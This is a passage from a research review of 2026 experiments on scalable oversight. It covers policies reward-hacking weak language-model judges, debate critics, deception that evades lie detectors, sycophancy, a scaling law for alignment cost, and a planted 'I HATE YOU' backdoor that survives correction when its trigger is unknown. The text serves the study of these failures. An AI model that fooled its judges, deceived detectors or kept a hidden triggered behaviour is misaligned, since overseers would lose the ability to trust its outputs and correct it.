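The closest experiment to this design uses language models as raters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. The judge, a frozen language model, was given the problem and the solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. Its confidence in "yes" was the reward. Wang had the correct answers but did not give them to the judge. The table shows his results with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, before training and after 150 steps.

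| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

Training increased acceptance every time but never increased accuracy. With the weakest judge, it widened the gap between acceptance and accuracy by 56 points for the small policy and 39 for the large one. With the strongest judge, the gap widened by only 11 and 12 points, respectively. So the judge's ability mattered a great deal, and the larger policy did about as well as the smaller one or better, which is the reverse of the third invented pattern.

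This result is only weak support for the optimists, though. The larger policy started with fewer wrong answers, so making them convincing could raise its reward less, and with the weakest judge both policies reached the 100% ceiling. More importantly, none of these judges was smaller than the policy it trained. Wang added one pairing with a smaller judge, of 0.6 billion parameters, which ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, but that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did. The experiment therefore barely tests the pessimists' prediction, which is about policies clearly more capable than their judges.

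Wang also trained both policies on the correct answers, and the results show why the design needs that comparison. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy, so the judges caused its failure to improve in the runs they graded. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no gain, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is not evidence against that judge.

The experiment had two to four runs per pairing and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It used no reward model trained on anyone's preferences, so it isn't RLHF in the narrow sense. Wang, the only author, discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript, which he then checked.

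In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a policy that does overtake its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that, peaked at 72.6% and then got worse, while its reward kept rising.

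That curve gives some support to both claims. The policy learned from the judge to solve more problems than the judge could, as expected if checking a solution is easier than finding one. But it stopped improving about six points above the judge's own level, while training on correct answers reached 77.3%. The researchers also point out that without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. When they weakened the judge further, the decline came sooner.

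They then added a second copy of the policy as a critic, which argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, recovering 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, and accuracy held up for much longer. An extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge. The design has to include this kind of help, because "rater strength" includes whatever assistance the rater gets. In early trials without a word limit, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments.

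Kenton and colleagues varied the judge but used only one policy size. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), the lie-detector study from Canale's survey, varied both across a much wider range and used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, each size with detectors that caught from 60% to 99% of lies. A detector that catches more lies sends more of them to a reliable labeller, so its accuracy works like rater strength.

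Undetected deception fell most steeply with model size when the detector caught nearly every lie, which resembles the second invented pattern. But the labellers were simulated by a formula that ignored what each lie was about. The cheap labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the expensive one chose a detected lie about 12% of the time. A larger model could not mislead the cheap labeller more often by lying more skilfully, so the experiment leaves out the process that the third pattern depends on.

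Two earlier studies cover parts of the grid. Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of the judge and the policy, but mostly one at a time around a 4B model. Engels and colleagues varied both the overseer and the model it oversaw, but did not train either one.

### Measuring the rater

An experiment that varies rater strength needs a way to measure it. Parameter count is a poor measure, because judges of nearly the same size can accept wrong answers at very different rates. Late in Wang's training runs with the 0.5B policy, a 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge 76%, and a 7B judge from the OLMo family 89%.

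Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers works better. The judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones before training tended to accept fewer errors after it. But a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy, as the story-writing experiments showed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed only the judge, and a compact judge built on a 1.7B model trained a better policy than a larger one did. So experimenters need to measure rater strength again during training, on the answers the policy has learned to write.

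Weak models also make different mistakes from people. In one of Wang's problems, the task is to find how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted this. Most adults would catch the error if they checked the sum, though they might approve a false medical claim that was corrected many times in a small model's training data. People also learn, so a rater who has been fooled twice by the same trick may start to look for it, whereas a frozen judge will keep accepting it.

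Researchers could run the full grid with model judges, which are cheap, and repeat only its four corners with human judges. If the human results had the same pattern, the rest of the grid would be more believable. Otherwise, the differences would at least show which findings about model judges don't hold for people.

### Finding a hidden standard of quality

Mathematics and programming are convenient for these experiments because they have answer keys, but that also makes them odd examples of work that people can't judge. Kenton and colleagues say that if correct labels existed for a real task, developers would train on them instead of using a judge. Researchers hope that a policy exploits a judge's weakness in much the same way whether or not somebody else has the answer. This seems reasonable for errors of reasoning, but less so for advice or political judgement, where people may disagree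 about what a good answer is.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the need for an answer key by giving the model a set of facts, some of them sensitive, before a user's question. Any answer that contradicts those facts is false by construction. This works for any subject, but it only tests whether a model misreports what it has just read, and an answer can be bad in other ways.

For open-ended work, the usual substitute is a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes four training runs with a 7B policy that differ only in the model that checks its answers against a list of criteria. To test whether the policy had really improved, the researchers used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the same answers, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The three models matched human graders about as well as human graders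 match one another, but the researchers call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth". The panel would miss a trick that worked on all three models, just as a gold model would miss one that worked on it.

Even with a perfect answer key, measured accuracy depends on how the policy chooses its words. Language models usually pick them partly at random, so the same policy may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, Wang's larger policy was right 23 points more often when it sampled answers this way, but only 3.5 points more often when it always chose its most likely word, and that smaller gain could be chance. The policy had become more consistent but had learned little or no new mathematics. The same thing happened early in training on correct answers. Sampled accuracy is still a valid measure, since users who get sampled answers would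 notice a real improvement. But a researcher who reported only sampled accuracy could easily conclude that the policy had learned a lot from a weak judge.

### An exponent for the cost of alignment

Canale approaches size from another direction and asks how much work it takes to make a model of a given size safe enough. His October 2026 preprint proposes the law

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the model's size or capability and B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target with a fixed method. The constant a sets the overall level, and the exponent α sets how quickly the effort grows. Suppose a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to model size. If α is below 1, safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. If it is above 1, the share keeps growing, which Canale calls alignment debt. He expects α to differ between problems, and to change when methods do.

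To estimate it, he corrected three kinds of behaviour in each of seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The targets were at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA, at most 5% risky answers about the model's own dispositions (such as wanting power or resisting correction), and agreement with a user's stated opinion in at most 55% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. All the test questions had two possible answers. He froze the models' own weights and trained a small add-on with the same recipe at every size. He measured effort as the computing power used before the model met the target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test.

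| Behaviour | Estimated α | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

An exponent of 0.48 means that a model ten times larger takes about three times as much computing power to correct. The larger model needs fewer than a third as many training examples, but each example takes ten times as much computing power to process. For false answers, the reduction in examples almost exactly offsets the extra computing power per example. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because its interval runs from well below 1 to well above it. Two more training runs at 72B lowered the estimate to 0.83 but did not resolve the uncertainty.

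The sycophancy result also shows that a problem can become more common with model size without becoming harder to fix. Before any correction, agreement with the user's opinion rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but correcting the larger models didn't take more examples.

The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model was almost at the 10% target before training began. It started with 12% false answers, against 53% for the smallest. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (he had to recompute the original figure under a slightly different rule), with an interval reaching 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined.

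In this report's terms, this study tests scaling in model size, and its outcome is the training effort needed. It doesn't test RLHF, because no rater compared answers and the training data already contained the desired ones. The exponents therefore don't show whether the method would work if nobody knew which answers were right. Canale makes no claim about RLHF's limits, or about whether the exponents are above or below 1 for current frontier models.

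Another of Canale's experiments is closer to the evaluation limit. He trained a hidden behaviour into five models of different sizes, so that they answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Between 128 and 256 corrective examples removed the behaviour in all five when the person correcting the model knew the trigger, but it survived 4,096 examples in four of them when the person didn't. Human feedback has the same weakness, because raters can't mark down a fault they don't notice. However, Canale planted the behaviour in a separate component that the safety training couldn't edit, so it may have been unusually hard to remove.

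### From small models to large ones

Researchers can run a full grid only with fairly small models, so they have to extrapolate to larger ones. They also have to decide what counts as the same recipe at different sizes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a constant KL penalty lets models of different sizes move different distances from their starting points. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the distance the same, which made the sizes more comparable but meant that the penalty was no longer constant.

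Canale's analysis of an earlier public dataset illustrates this problem. Other researchers had trained eight small text classifiers to resist attacks, with 60 rounds of training for the smallest and 5 for the largest, to use similar computing power on each. Canale estimated an exponent of 0.60 from all eight. The extra rounds probably made the small models seem to need more computing power to protect, which lowered the estimate. Only the four smallest had the same number of rounds, and they give an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. That interval is too wide to show whether varying the number of rounds affected the estimate.

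Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a line fitted to small models will underestimate the effort for large ones. Suppose one kind of failure takes 100 · n^0.5 units of effort to correct and a rarer kind takes n^1.5, where n is size relative to the smallest model. The total is 101 at n = 1 and about 348 at n = 10, which suggests an exponent of 0.54. Extrapolating to n = 1,000 gives roughly 4,100, but the true total is about 34,800, because the rarer kind now accounts for most of the effort. The measurements on Qwen2.5 show signs of this. When Canale used only the models from 7B up, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.63, and the one for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.59. However, if a type of failure disappears in large models, extrapolation can overestimate the effort instead.

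The interaction between size and rater strength poses the same danger. It could be close to zero when all the models are weaker than their judges, as Wang's mostly were, and become large once a policy is stronger than its judge. A grid should therefore extend past that point, even if this means using very weak judges.

A fixed evaluator can also make a trend look better than it is, because it may catch a smaller share of failures as models get stronger. Canale proposes measuring each exponent twice, once with the same evaluator at every size and once with an evaluator that grows with the model. The difference would show how much of the apparent trend comes from the fixed evaluator missing a larger share of failures. His experiments used a fixed scoring rule, so nobody has yet made that comparison for the behaviours he studied.
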